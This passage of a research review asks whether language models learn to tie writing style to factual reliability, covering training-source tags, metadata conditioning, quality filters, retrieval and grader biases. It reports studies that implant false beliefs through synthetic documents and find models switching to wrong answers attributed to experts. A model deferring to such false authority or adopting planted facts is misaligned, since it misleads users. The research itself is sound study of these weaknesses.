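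The researchers' best guess is that the mechanism depends on the direction of training updates. Training on a text slightly changes the model's parameters. If learning a definition changes them in roughly the same direction as learning the matching answers, then learning the definition also improves the answers. The researchers measured these directions after the first stage and found that they were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the process more abstractly, with the model inferring a source's reliability because that reliability explains the rest of the data.

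The researchers also looked for signs that the model used the tags while answering. They trained simple classifiers to identify an alias's tag from the model's internal activity as it processed a question about that alias. The classifiers failed in the standard set-up. The tag therefore probably had its effect during learning, rather than by making the model recall a definition's source and discount the definition when answering.

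Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis gives more weight to what happens when the model answers. They tested it on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to invite common misconceptions. A simple classifier could predict better than chance whether an answer would be truthful from the model's internal activity after it read the question. The classifier scored about 65% on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the signal came from the question's style or from a false assumption in it.

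Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions. On the remaining questions, an automatic grader found that the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. The questions are factually unrelated, so they argue that the model had shifted to a truthful persona instead of learning new facts. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help.

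But a model can exploit patterns in TruthfulQA, as the researchers acknowledge, because "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthfulness, as judged by human graders, rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers still cut truthfulness to 31%, so there is stronger evidence that a general persona can make a model less truthful than that it can make one more truthful.

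For a more controlled test, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations attributed to invented speakers. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and speakers differed in how often they used the true one. In one version of the data, some speakers were reliable on every operator and others on none. If a new speaker had been right about three operators, a model trained on this version gave true answers for that speaker on a fourth.

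In another version, each established speaker was right about a different mixture of operators, and the generalisation failed. The model gave wrong answers for the most truthful newcomer because the established speaker who most resembled the newcomer was wrong about the fourth operator. Apparently, a model can generalise a speaker's reliability from one subject to another only if speakers in its data who are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others.

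These small models also seemed to compute both answers before producing one. Classifiers could extract the true result from the model's internal activity at least 92% of the time and the false result at least 79% of the time, whichever speaker the equation belonged to. Entanglement would need a mechanism like this. In the experiment, though, a dedicated symbol identified each speaker, so the model never had to identify speakers by style. Joshi and colleagues also say that they don't know which features real models use to group truthful sources, or whether those features are spurious.

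Li and colleagues' experiment includes a rough check on which account applies to style. If LLaMA-2 had stored both versions and chosen between them by style, test sentences written like a novel should have made it favor the novels' facts. The researchers tried such sentences, including one that placed a birthday "on the unforgettable day of" a given date. The average preference for newspapers over novels barely changed, from 63.9% to 64.8%, and they concluded that the style of the test sentence had no significant effect.

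Large changes cancel out in the average. For birth dates the score fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, while for majors it rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. The wording of the test clearly affected which version the model favoured, but not consistently in the direction that entanglement predicts. One flowery phrase is also a much smaller change than a whole answer written in another style, so this is only slight evidence that the preference operates during learning.

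### Real data and newer models

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to real data, because all their biographies were synthetic. They also lacked the resources to test the hypothesis in pretraining. Every model that preferred formal styles had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the experiments show that the preference exists but not how it arose. Testing that would require pretraining otherwise similar models on datasets that differ in how closely formal text agrees with the rest of the data.

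Contradictions are probably harder to detect in ordinary pretraining than in these experiments, where many texts described the same few people. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models in training often don't see several documents at once, let alone several on one subject. To detect a contradiction, a model must therefore rely on what it has already learned. This may slow learning without preventing it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model also received definitions and answers as separate texts, and it still learned which tag went with correct definitions.

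No published study appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. LLaMA-2-7B is small and old by current standards. The trend in the Pythia family suggests that larger models might have a stronger preference, but better training data or later training could equally have weakened it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times the size of LLaMA-2-7B, by fine-tuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact. One set, for example, presented 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes. They then had another AI model rewrite the documents to change how credible they looked.

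Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous or invented ones, or removing them, made no difference to how far the model adopted the false fact. This counts against the idea that pretraining teaches models to learn more from reputable sources, since well-known institutions should already have a good record in the model's data. However, 40,000 documents that all agree may be persuasive enough to hide any effect of reputation. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually adopted the more plausible false facts with 10,000 documents or fewer. Source names can matter when a model reads conflicting texts in its prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models in this setting preferred institutional sources, but that repetition could reverse the preference.

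Replacing technical language with lay terms somewhat reduced the model's adoption of the false facts on some tests. This fits Li and colleagues' results if lay wording also made the documents less formal. But the rewriting often also made the documents more generic, and Slocum and colleagues say they cannot tell which change caused the reduction. The reduction was clearest on a test that uses highly technical descriptions, for which documents in lay terms would have prepared the model poorly. Overall, how credible the documents seemed mattered less than whether they agreed with one another and stated the false fact directly.

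## What source labels and text types do in pretraining

Li and colleagues lacked the resources to test their idea in pretraining. Other researchers have pretrained models from scratch on web pages. Some labeled each page with its source, and others trained each model on a single type of text. Most of them wanted cheaper or better models and were not studying style, but their results bear on the claim that models learn which kinds of text to rely on.

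Researchers call the labelling method metadata conditioning. They place a short description of the source, usually a web address, in front of each document, and the model learns to predict the document x given its label c:

L = the average of −log p̂(x | c) over labelled documents.

Most methods that put a source label, such as a web address, before the training text leave the label out of the loss. A page about Tim Cook, the Apple executive, might be a biography or a meme ("Tim doesn't cook anymore"), and the model can use the address to predict which before the first word. Without an address, it has to infer this from the text, including its style.

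### Useful biographies among junk

The idea comes largely from an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which trained small models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of knowledge they stored per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li then reduced the useful biographies to one-eighth of the training text. The rest was junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so large that the same person rarely appeared twice.

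With junk in the training data, the model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but the amount it stored fell by as much as a factor of 20. After 300 exposures to each fact, it stored only a third of what it had stored without junk, and after 1,000 it had nearly caught up.

Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography worked much better. At 100 exposures, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures it disappeared, even though nobody had told the model what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that domain names such as Wikipedia's could serve the same purpose in real data, because a model could learn on its own which sites were rich in knowledge.

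The junk, however, was useless only because each fact appeared too rarely to memorise. It was neither false nor written in a different style. When the researchers replaced it with heavily repeated biographies of 1,000 people, the new text did no harm. The model had learned which documents were worth memorising, not which were correct. The factor of 20 is also specific to this mixture. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the knowledge a model takes from the useful part of its data can jump abruptly as the proportions or the model's size change.

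### Web addresses on real pages

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested domain names as labels for real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each document began with its domain name for the first 90% of training and had no label for the last 10%. The unlabelled stage was necessary because people don't normally include a domain name when they ask a question. A model trained with labels throughout averaged only 50.3% on ten tests without labels, compared with 55.7% for a model trained in the ordinary way.

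With the unlabelled stage, the average score rose to 56.7%. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so the labels saved a third of the data. The score on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the ordinary model with more data reached 37.8%. Scores fell slightly on three of the ten tests, which cover commonsense, physical and social reasoning. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per experiment.

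Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, as did using short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography". The benefit therefore seems to come from grouping related documents, whether by source or by subject. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise the more useful groups, or that grouping may help it organise what it learns, regardless of quality. Only the first explanation resembles the consistency hypothesis, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

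*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared three kinds of label: a full URL, a score for educational quality, and a topic combined with a format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". The models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Only URLs helped. The model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, and after the full 100 billion it averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model.

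That advantage appeared only when each prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. The researchers also failed to reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' two-stage recipe, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that the quality scores had been too coarse. The dataset excluded pages that scored below 3 out of 5, so a rounded score could take only three values. When the researchers kept one more digit of the score, training with quality labels for 60 billion tokens also matched ordinary training for 100 billion. More detailed topic and format labels took 80 billion. Final average accuracy was 47.3% with either kind of label and 47.7% with web addresses, so the labels mainly reduced the data needed rather than greatly improving accuracy.

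A URL's domain identifies the site, and the path after it often names the page's subject. In *Beyond URLs*, domains alone gave an average of 47.2%, paths alone 46.9% and full URLs 47.7%. A model trained with full URLs may therefore learn from both the publisher and the topic.

The same researchers tested whether labels affect how models represent writing style. They trained classifiers to identify which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article, using only a model's internal activity as it read the opening. The classifiers did best on models trained with addresses or detailed topic labels. This is some evidence that learning about sources improves a model's representation of style, although the classifiers may also have used differences in the subjects the journalists cover. The researchers did not test whether the models connected anyone's style with accuracy.

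### When the prompt is too short

The need for five worked examples fits an earlier experiment with artificial languages. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated sequences of symbols from grammars with five levels of rules. Each level had two versions, which made 32 possible grammars. Labels on half of the training sequences showed which version was used at none, one, three or all five levels. After training, the researchers gave each model the start of an unlabeled sequence and counted how often it completed the sequence grammatically.

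| Levels revealed in training | Correct after 5 symbols | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With prompts of five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels almost always failed. During training they could often get the grammar from the label, so they were worse at inferring it from a few symbols. With longer prompts they caught up with the unlabelled model, and the model that had seen three levels did slightly better.

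Most language models, like the unlabelled model in this experiment, are not told where a document comes from. They have to recognise the kind of text from its first few words, and the experiment suggests that having to do this makes them better at it. Experiments with labels may therefore provide little evidence of how strongly an ordinary model relies on style. However, the artificial grammars contain no facts, so the experiment has no equivalent of a reliable or unreliable source.

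### Supplying an address with the question

A model trained on labelled documents also responds to labels when people use it. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses in front of the same test questions, without worked examples. They used the addresses of 4chan, an anonymous image board known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster, a trivia site.

| Address supplied | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
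|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The first two tests consist of school science questions. The largest gap was on CommonsenseQA, where the model's accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the trivia site's address than with 4chan's. Each test has about 1,000 questions, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the differences between using 4chan's address and using no address could be due to chance.

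This comes close to measuring entanglement, because the model and the questions stayed the same while the implied source changed. But a trivia site's address also suggests a quiz, which may help a model answer quiz questions regardless of what it has learned about the site's accuracy. Gao and colleagues made up an address containing the words "fact quiz master", and it improved commonsense answers by 6 points. The site did not exist, so the training data contained no record of its accuracy, and the model must have been responding to the words in the address. The model also chose between given answers and wrote no prose in the style of either site.

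The effect depended on training with labels. When the researchers gave a model trained without them a suitable web address for each test, its average score rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%. Some developers now train the models they release with labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes pretraining an open model with the content type, language, domain and source written before each document.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi looked at free writing. They computed the model's scores for the next word with and without a label, then exaggerated the difference:

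score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label).

At γ = 1 the model follows the label, and larger values amplify the label's effect. The researchers gave the model the label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty and asked it to continue "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". At γ = 2 the model gave the reason as "his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4 it said that he wore too much jewellery.

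The label specified fashion as the topic as well as a blog style, which explains the makeup, so this is not clear evidence that a blog style makes the model less accurate. The model still made historical errors at γ = 0, where the label has no influence, such as claiming that Caesar had to flee to Greece to escape the Roman legions.

The model also made errors when given the addresses of respectable sites. Given a medical news site's address and the prompt "Paris is known for", it credited the city with discovering insulin and X-rays, although insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg. With the *New York Times* address, it wrongly called Paris the largest city in Europe. Fan and colleagues describe that continuation as "factual and formal", and it reads like a list of facts.

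GPT-4o also rated 50 continuations on health. With an amplified label for a health knowledge article, the average rating rose from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10. The rating combined correctness with coherence, relevance and reasonableness, so it does not measure how much accuracy improved.

### Training on one type of text

*Register Always Matters* varies the training text itself. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to sort web documents by register, then trained a separate model on each register. Every model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, with some text repeated for the rarer registers. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over nine tests, without giving it worked examples.

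| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
| Unsorted web text | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion, including reviews and sermons | 44.7% |
| How-to pages and recipes | 44.7% |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 44.1% |
| Informational pages, including wikis | 43.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
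| News alone | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine translations | 37.4% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The ranking does not follow formality, since news did worse than opinion pieces and discussion forums. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that models preferred facts from newspaper-style text, because a model can favor facts from news and still learn too little from news alone to answer questions about science or household objects. Each text type had only one model, so differences of half a point may be chance.

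Mixing types worked better than almost any single type. The best mixture averaged 47.5%, with equal parts of how-to pages, descriptions, opinion and pages that both instruct and inform. Without opinion, the average was 46.6%. Adding opinion also improved results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, so training on a mixture that was a quarter opinion did not make the model worse at factual questions. When the researchers added narrative and then discussion forums, the average fell to 47.2% and then 46.4%. Each addition reduced the share of the other types, which could explain the decline.

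Results on individual tests varied more than the averages. The model trained on how-to pages was among the best on PIQA, a test of how to do things with physical objects, but it barely beat guessing on tests of world knowledge. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations and barely beat guessing on the harder science questions. The informational model was best on science and MMLU but mediocre or poor on most other tests.

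The subject matter of these pages is enough to explain the pattern. Instructions for fixing a tap explain how pipes and washers behave but don't cover anatomy or US politics. Stories describe how people react to one another. A model trained only on how-to pages may fail at anatomy because those pages contain so little about it, and rewriting them in a formal style would not add any anatomy.

A model may also score higher when its training text resembles the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that choosing documents for their similarity to benchmark questions gave the same performance with 35% to 55% of the computing power. Training on a particular register could therefore produce good scores because that register happens to resemble the tests.

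*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) compares formal and informal text more directly, in further training on Québec French. Each of nine models was trained separately on equal amounts of formal and informal text. On a test of Québec expressions, models scored 5.3 points higher on average after training on formal text than on informal text, and informal text made eight of the nine worse than before. Yet informal text improved all nine on expressions in standard French, which suggests that informal writing does not simply make models less accurate. The formal and informal texts also came from different documents, so they differed in content as well as register.

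### Filters that select for style

Developers usually train on a mix of styles, and they change that mix when they filter web pages for quality. They typically score every page with a small classifier and keep the high-scoring ones. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational pages, a Llama model rated several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers then trained a smaller classifier to predict those ratings for pages across the web.

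Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much these scores depend on presentation. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions with three filters. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Average scores from two filters from Nemotron-CC, a later dataset, rose more, from about 1.2 to 1.6. Depending on the filter, 5% to 7% of pages crossed the usual threshold of 3 only after rewriting.

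The rewritten text scored higher on the FineWeb-Edu filter in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined. The rewriting may also have removed clutter or introduced errors, so wording alone may not explain the whole increase. Even so, such a filter probably gives encyclopaedic prose a larger share of the training data than it would get for its content alone.

Other filters favour other styles. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain that such a classifier often learns to tell a small set of good examples from ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier would give page x the score

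s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where the two terms are the probabilities of the page among the good examples and on the web. The score is high for pages that are typical of the good examples and unusual elsewhere. If some kind of page were 20 times as common among the good examples as on the web, it would score 20/21, or about 0.95.

The texts chosen as good examples for a quality filter largely determine which styles survive. The developers of Llama used Wikipedia. The developers of DCLM, a large filtered dataset, used OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and responses for training assistants, and posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain-language explanations. DCLM's filter therefore favours accessible explanations.

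Training on such accessible text does not seem to make models less accurate. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on pages chosen with the same two sources, and the models' accuracy on school science questions generally rose as the selection became stricter. Gao and colleagues also found that models trained on DCLM did better than models trained on the larger collection it was selected from. Plain style may not be the cause, since Nait Saada and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of filtering to the removal of bad pages.

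Filtering can also change how accurate each style is within the training data. Suppose that 30% of web pages in both formal and casual styles are good (90% accurate), 40% are fair (80%) and 30% are poor (60%), so each style averages 77%. A filter that gives formal style a bonus might admit good and fair formal pages but only good casual ones. The surviving casual text would then be more accurate (90%) than the surviving formal text (84%). These numbers are invented, and studies of the open web, such as those of health pages, can't establish whether this happens in practice.

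### Keeping the facts the same

In all of these pretraining experiments on real text, style varied along with other features. A domain name identifies a publisher with its own subjects and audience, and registers differ in subject matter. Quality scores also combine content and presentation. For example, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes the highest-ranked pages as both rich in knowledge and well structured.

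To isolate the effect of style, researchers would need to pretrain otherwise identical models on the same facts written in different ways. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did something similar with invented events, but fine-tuned existing models, which had already learned from ordinary text. Researchers could create suitable material by rewriting real pages, as developers already do to improve pretraining data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, for example, have 100,000 pages in two versions, but used them to test filters, not to train language models.

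Even training one model on each version would show only which style is easier to learn from. To test whether a model learns to associate style with accuracy, researchers would also have to make the text in one style more accurate than the text in the other.

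## Whether models judge a text by its style when they read

Researchers can hold the facts constant much more easily once a model has finished training, by putting the same claim into its prompt in several styles and seeing whether its answer changes. Models also often read text in different styles in ordinary use, because many assistants search the web and answer from the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If a model learned in training to associate formality with accuracy, it might give formal pages more weight than casual ones.

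### Two web pages that disagree

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test of this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they gave a model two passages, one supporting each answer, and told it to use only those passages. They left out the web addresses, so the model saw only the text. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

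Reading difficulty did not predict the win rate for any of the five models. For every model except GPT-4, the best predictor was how closely the passage matched the question. The researchers then edited the passages, mostly with the help of another model. Opening a passage with a statement that it was about the question raised its win rate substantially. Making the text more technical, objective or confident, or adding scientific references, either made no difference or lowered the win rate.

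However, these edits also changed the content. One original passage described landline phones as "probably more secure" than cell phones and advised readers to use them to verify strange requests. The objective version weakened the claim to "may offer more secure communication" and omitted the advice. Because this version makes a weaker case, a lower win rate would not mean that the model disfavours objective prose.

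The technical rewrites also shared less wording with the question. The longest phrase they shared with it averaged 2.0 words, compared with 2.4 when the researchers only added an invented author's contact details. Because matching the question mattered so much, this difference could have hidden a small benefit of technical style. The models, which included Llama 2 and an early Claude, are also several generations old.

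### One false fact in nineteen wordings

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, used short templates to control the content more tightly. They made a false version of each of 3,462 facts and expressed it in 19 ways. The formal wording might be "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London", and the wording for a child "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London."

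After each statement, they asked the model whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. They counted only facts that the model had answered correctly without the false statement, and calculated

context-following rate = C / (C + M),

where C is the number of times the model followed the false statement and M the number of times it kept to the true fact.

Across 16 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, formal wording, child-directed wording and emotional appeals all ranked as significantly more persuasive than chance would predict. Casual and social media wordings did not differ significantly from chance. These results seem inconsistent with the idea that models generally give less weight to accessible or warm text, since child-directed wording is usually very accessible and warm.

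The child-directed templates may have had advantages other than simple language, though. Some included an affirmation such as "That's right". Suppositions ("Suppose London is the capital of France") were also unusually persuasive, but they don't assert anything, so the model may have been following the user's premise instead of accepting a claim.

With longer texts, the effect of style seems to depend on the question. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B write false passages of about 500 words in six styles, including a Wikipedia entry, a news report, a blog and technical language. Formal, objective passages misled models more on questions that required a single fact, such as who directed a film. Narrative, subjective passages misled them more on questions that required several facts, such as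 where the film's director was born. A general tendency to accept formal text more readily would not explain the second result.

### The name of the source

Most other experiments on credibility change the name of the source but not the prose. Source and style are easy to confuse because a government agency usually writes more formally than someone on social media.

Schuster and colleagues removed prose style by presenting conflicting facts about fictional people and organisations in tables. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the names changed the model's answer:

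source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named).

The preference for institutions over private individuals and social media accounts held in 11 of the 13 models, and government agencies ranked above newspapers overall. To measure the effect of repetition, the researchers compared a government agency's table with a social media account's. Showing the account's table twice shifted the preference by an average of 30 percentage points, enough to reverse it in every model. Crediting a single copy to two different accounts shifted it by only 6 points, so the models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources that agreed.

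Models show much weaker preferences between real news outlets. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers. They then told the model that a named outlet had given a figure, which was either correct or wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction, and asked again. The 132 outlets varied in popularity and reliability.

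Over nearly 670,000 trials, how far the model moved its answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with the outlet's popularity. Larger and newer models gave reliability no more weight than smaller and older ones.

The models could partly distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones. When the researchers prompted them to rate each outlet before answering, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with established reliability scores. Rating the outlets first also increased the correlation between reliability and the change in the answer, but only to 0.09. Perhaps the difference between two news outlets is too subtle to affect an answer much, unlike the difference between a government agency and an anonymous account.

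A single phrase about expertise can strongly affect which answer a model gives. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models on multiple-choice questions, with extended reasoning turned off where possible. When the prompt said that a subject expert had chosen a particular wrong option, the models switched to it on 41.1% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. When the prompt attributed the same option to most people who had seen the question, they switched on 12.5%. The switch rate for the expert prompt ranged from 17% for GPT-5.4 to 66% for Gemma 4.

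Formal writing often mentions experts, institutions and published research. An experimenter who adds such references when rewriting a casual passage formally could mistake the effect of citing authorities for an effect of style.

### When the name and the prose agree

*The SMeL Test* varies writing style and web address together. GPT-4o wrote documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of seven kinds of source, including Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, 4chan and fan fiction. Nearly all of them carried a matching web address. The researchers told each model to ignore unreliable sources, then asked for a figure, such as an agency's budget, for which two documents gave different values.

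When Britannica contradicted fan fiction, GPT-4o failed to give Britannica's figure in 24% of trials and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, failed in 3%. But when fan fiction was the only document with an answer, o3 repeated its figure in 99.8% of trials, despite an instruction to say "I don't know". Models are evidently better at choosing the more reliable of two sources than at rejecting an unreliable one when no other source has an answer.

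The researchers also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and the other from an unreliable site. They made the articles in each pair contradict each other on a trivial detail, such as the colour of a politician's shirt.

| Model | Errors on synthetic documents | Errors on real news pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3% | 24.0% |

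The researchers suggest that the news pairs were harder because both articles were written like news, whereas a *New York Times* article and a 4chan post look different. If that is right, the models do use style to judge reliability. But the two sets of documents also differed in subject and in the kind of detail that conflicted. Gemini answered "I don't know" on 22% of the news pairs, which counted as an error, and these answers account for most of its higher error rate. In one case it wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but still did not choose.

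A cleaner test would swap the labels, putting 4chan's address on the encyclopaedic text and Britannica's on the 4chan post. The result would show whether the source's name or the prose influences the model more.

### Search tools that rank by style

A model can only judge the pages a search tool returns. Many search tools use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The tool computes an embedding for the question and one for each page, then ranks the pages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's.

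Style can affect these rankings. *ABNIRML* (2020) reports tests of search models on sentences from Yahoo Answers that people had rewritten to be more or less formal. Newer models could be sensitive to formality, which earlier ones usually were not, but they did not always favour formal text. One based on BERT, an early language model, ranked informal answers to questions about family above formal ones.

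*Writing Style Matters* (2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite Wikipedia passages in nine styles. Ten search models then ranked the rewrites and the original by similarity to a question that the passage answered. Most of the newer embedding models ranked four styles lowest: informal with emojis, energetic, friendly with personal anecdotes, and emotive. The original text and a version in "clear" and "simple" language ranked among the highest, and two models put the clear version first.

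Some of that disadvantage may come from the content. The energetic, friendly and emotive versions were longer than the originals, and an anecdote about a holiday makes a passage less relevant to a question about history. Similarity also measures relevance rather than accuracy, so a low rank doesn't mean that the search tool rated a passage as false. When the question was informal, most of the models ranked the informal version higher, so people who type casually may get more casual pages.

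An embedding model can have such biases without being good at recognising style. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) found that embeddings designed to represent meaning consistently fail at style tasks, such as identifying authors.

### Graders that mistake style for accuracy

Researchers who compare the accuracy of friendly and technical answers often have too many answers to check by hand, so they use a model to grade them. If style affects its grades, the experiment can show a difference in accuracy that does not exist.

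*Writing Style Matters* describes a test in which embedding models scored answers from four language models by their similarity to a reference answer. People had marked all the answers correct, so the scores should have been about equal. But most of the embedding models gave higher scores to FlanT5, which wrote the shortest answers, than to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. For one question about a film, the reference answer was "Fifty Pills". FlanT5 gave only the title, while Llama 2 wrote a full sentence that also named the director and a television series. A friendly assistant that answers in full sentences would probably score lower too.

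Chat models used as graders have other weaknesses. *Writing Style Matters* cites research in which they overlooked factual errors and preferred answers from their own family of models. Ravikiran and Vohra cite several studies in which appeals to authority influenced model judges. A grader influenced in this way could favour a formal answer over a friendly one that states the same fact, because the formal answer cites an institution.

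The size of the resulting error depends on how the grader treats right and wrong answers in each style. If a is the true accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

measured accuracy = a × t + (1 − a) × f.

In this invented example, the grader is slightly more generous to technical prose:

| | Technical answers | Accessible answers |
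|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (a) | 80% | 80% |
| Correct answers accepted (t) | 97% | 92% |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 20% | 10% |
| Measured accuracy | 81.6% | 75.6% |

The experiment would show 6 points of entanglement when the true amount is zero. The grader would still look trustworthy because it grades about 93% of all the answers correctly. A high overall rate of agreement with people therefore does not rule out this error.

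People need to check a random sample of answers in each style separately. That gives estimates of t and f for each style, and rearranging the formula recovers the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − f) / (t − f).

For the accessible answers, (0.756 − 0.10) / (0.92 − 0.10) = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.80 for the technical answers, so the gap disappears.

Style can influence people too. *ABNIRML* raises the possibility that annotators are more likely to select an answer because it is formal. Style should influence them less if they only check whether the facts agree with a reference answer, or if they extract the claim from the prose before they judge it.

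Exact-match scoring requires no judgement. A program compares the model's answer with a key, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option, so tone cannot affect the comparison. But this works only if the program can find the answer. A strict match with "Fifty Pills" would reject Llama 2's correct answer because it was a full sentence. Even when Ravikiran and Vohra asked for a single letter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no usable letter in 11% of trials with misleading cues, while GPT-5.4 always gave one. Counting such replies as wrong would understate the accuracy of a friendly model that tends to chat when it should give a letter, so researchers should report them separately.

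One compromise is to let the model write in the requested style and put its final answer on a separate line for the program to read. The style then doesn't affect how the program scores the answer, but the program doesn't check any other claim in the response.

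## Whether plainer answers are less accurate answers

Researchers can test whether a model's writing style affects its accuracy by changing only the prompt. Several groups have run similar experiments. Plainer answers tend to lose something, mostly information, but few of the experiments checked whether what remained was true.

### Three ways to lose accuracy

A person might ask a model to restate this sentence in plain language: "Antibiotics kill many bacteria or stop them growing, but they have no effect on the viruses that cause colds."

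The model might write "Antibiotics don't work on colds." That is true, but it leaves out what antibiotics do work on. This omission comes from shortening the text.

Or the model might replace "bacteria" with an easier word and write "Antibiotics kill germs." Viruses are germs too, so a reader with a cold could reasonably conclude that antibiotics would help. This is distortion, in which simplifying introduces a falsehood.

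The model might also write "An antibiotic will clear up your cold", because casual text often repeats that misconception. If the same model gets the point right in technical prose, the error is an example of entanglement. The correct sentence, "An antibiotic won't clear up your cold", is just as short and plain, so neither brevity nor simplification can explain the error.

Checking whether each statement is true is enough to identify omission, because a text that only omits things contains no new errors. Distinguishing distortion from entanglement is harder. One approach is to ask questions with simple answers, such as a date or a yes or no. These answers leave nothing to simplify, so if accuracy falls, distortion is an unlikely cause. Another approach is to give the model a source text. The model then relies less on what it learned in training, so any errors are more likely to be distortion.

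### What plain definitions leave out

There is strong evidence that plainer answers leave information out. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) tested five models on 164 English nouns that have several meanings, as "bat" does. They asked for a definition, a definition "in simple language", and an explanation "like I am 5 years old". They counted a response as complete if the model gave every main meaning listed in the WordNet database of English words, mentioned that there were other meanings, or asked which one the reader meant.

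| Model | Ordinary definition | Simple language | For a five-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.7% | 44.4% | 15.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.7% | 37.3% | 3.3% |
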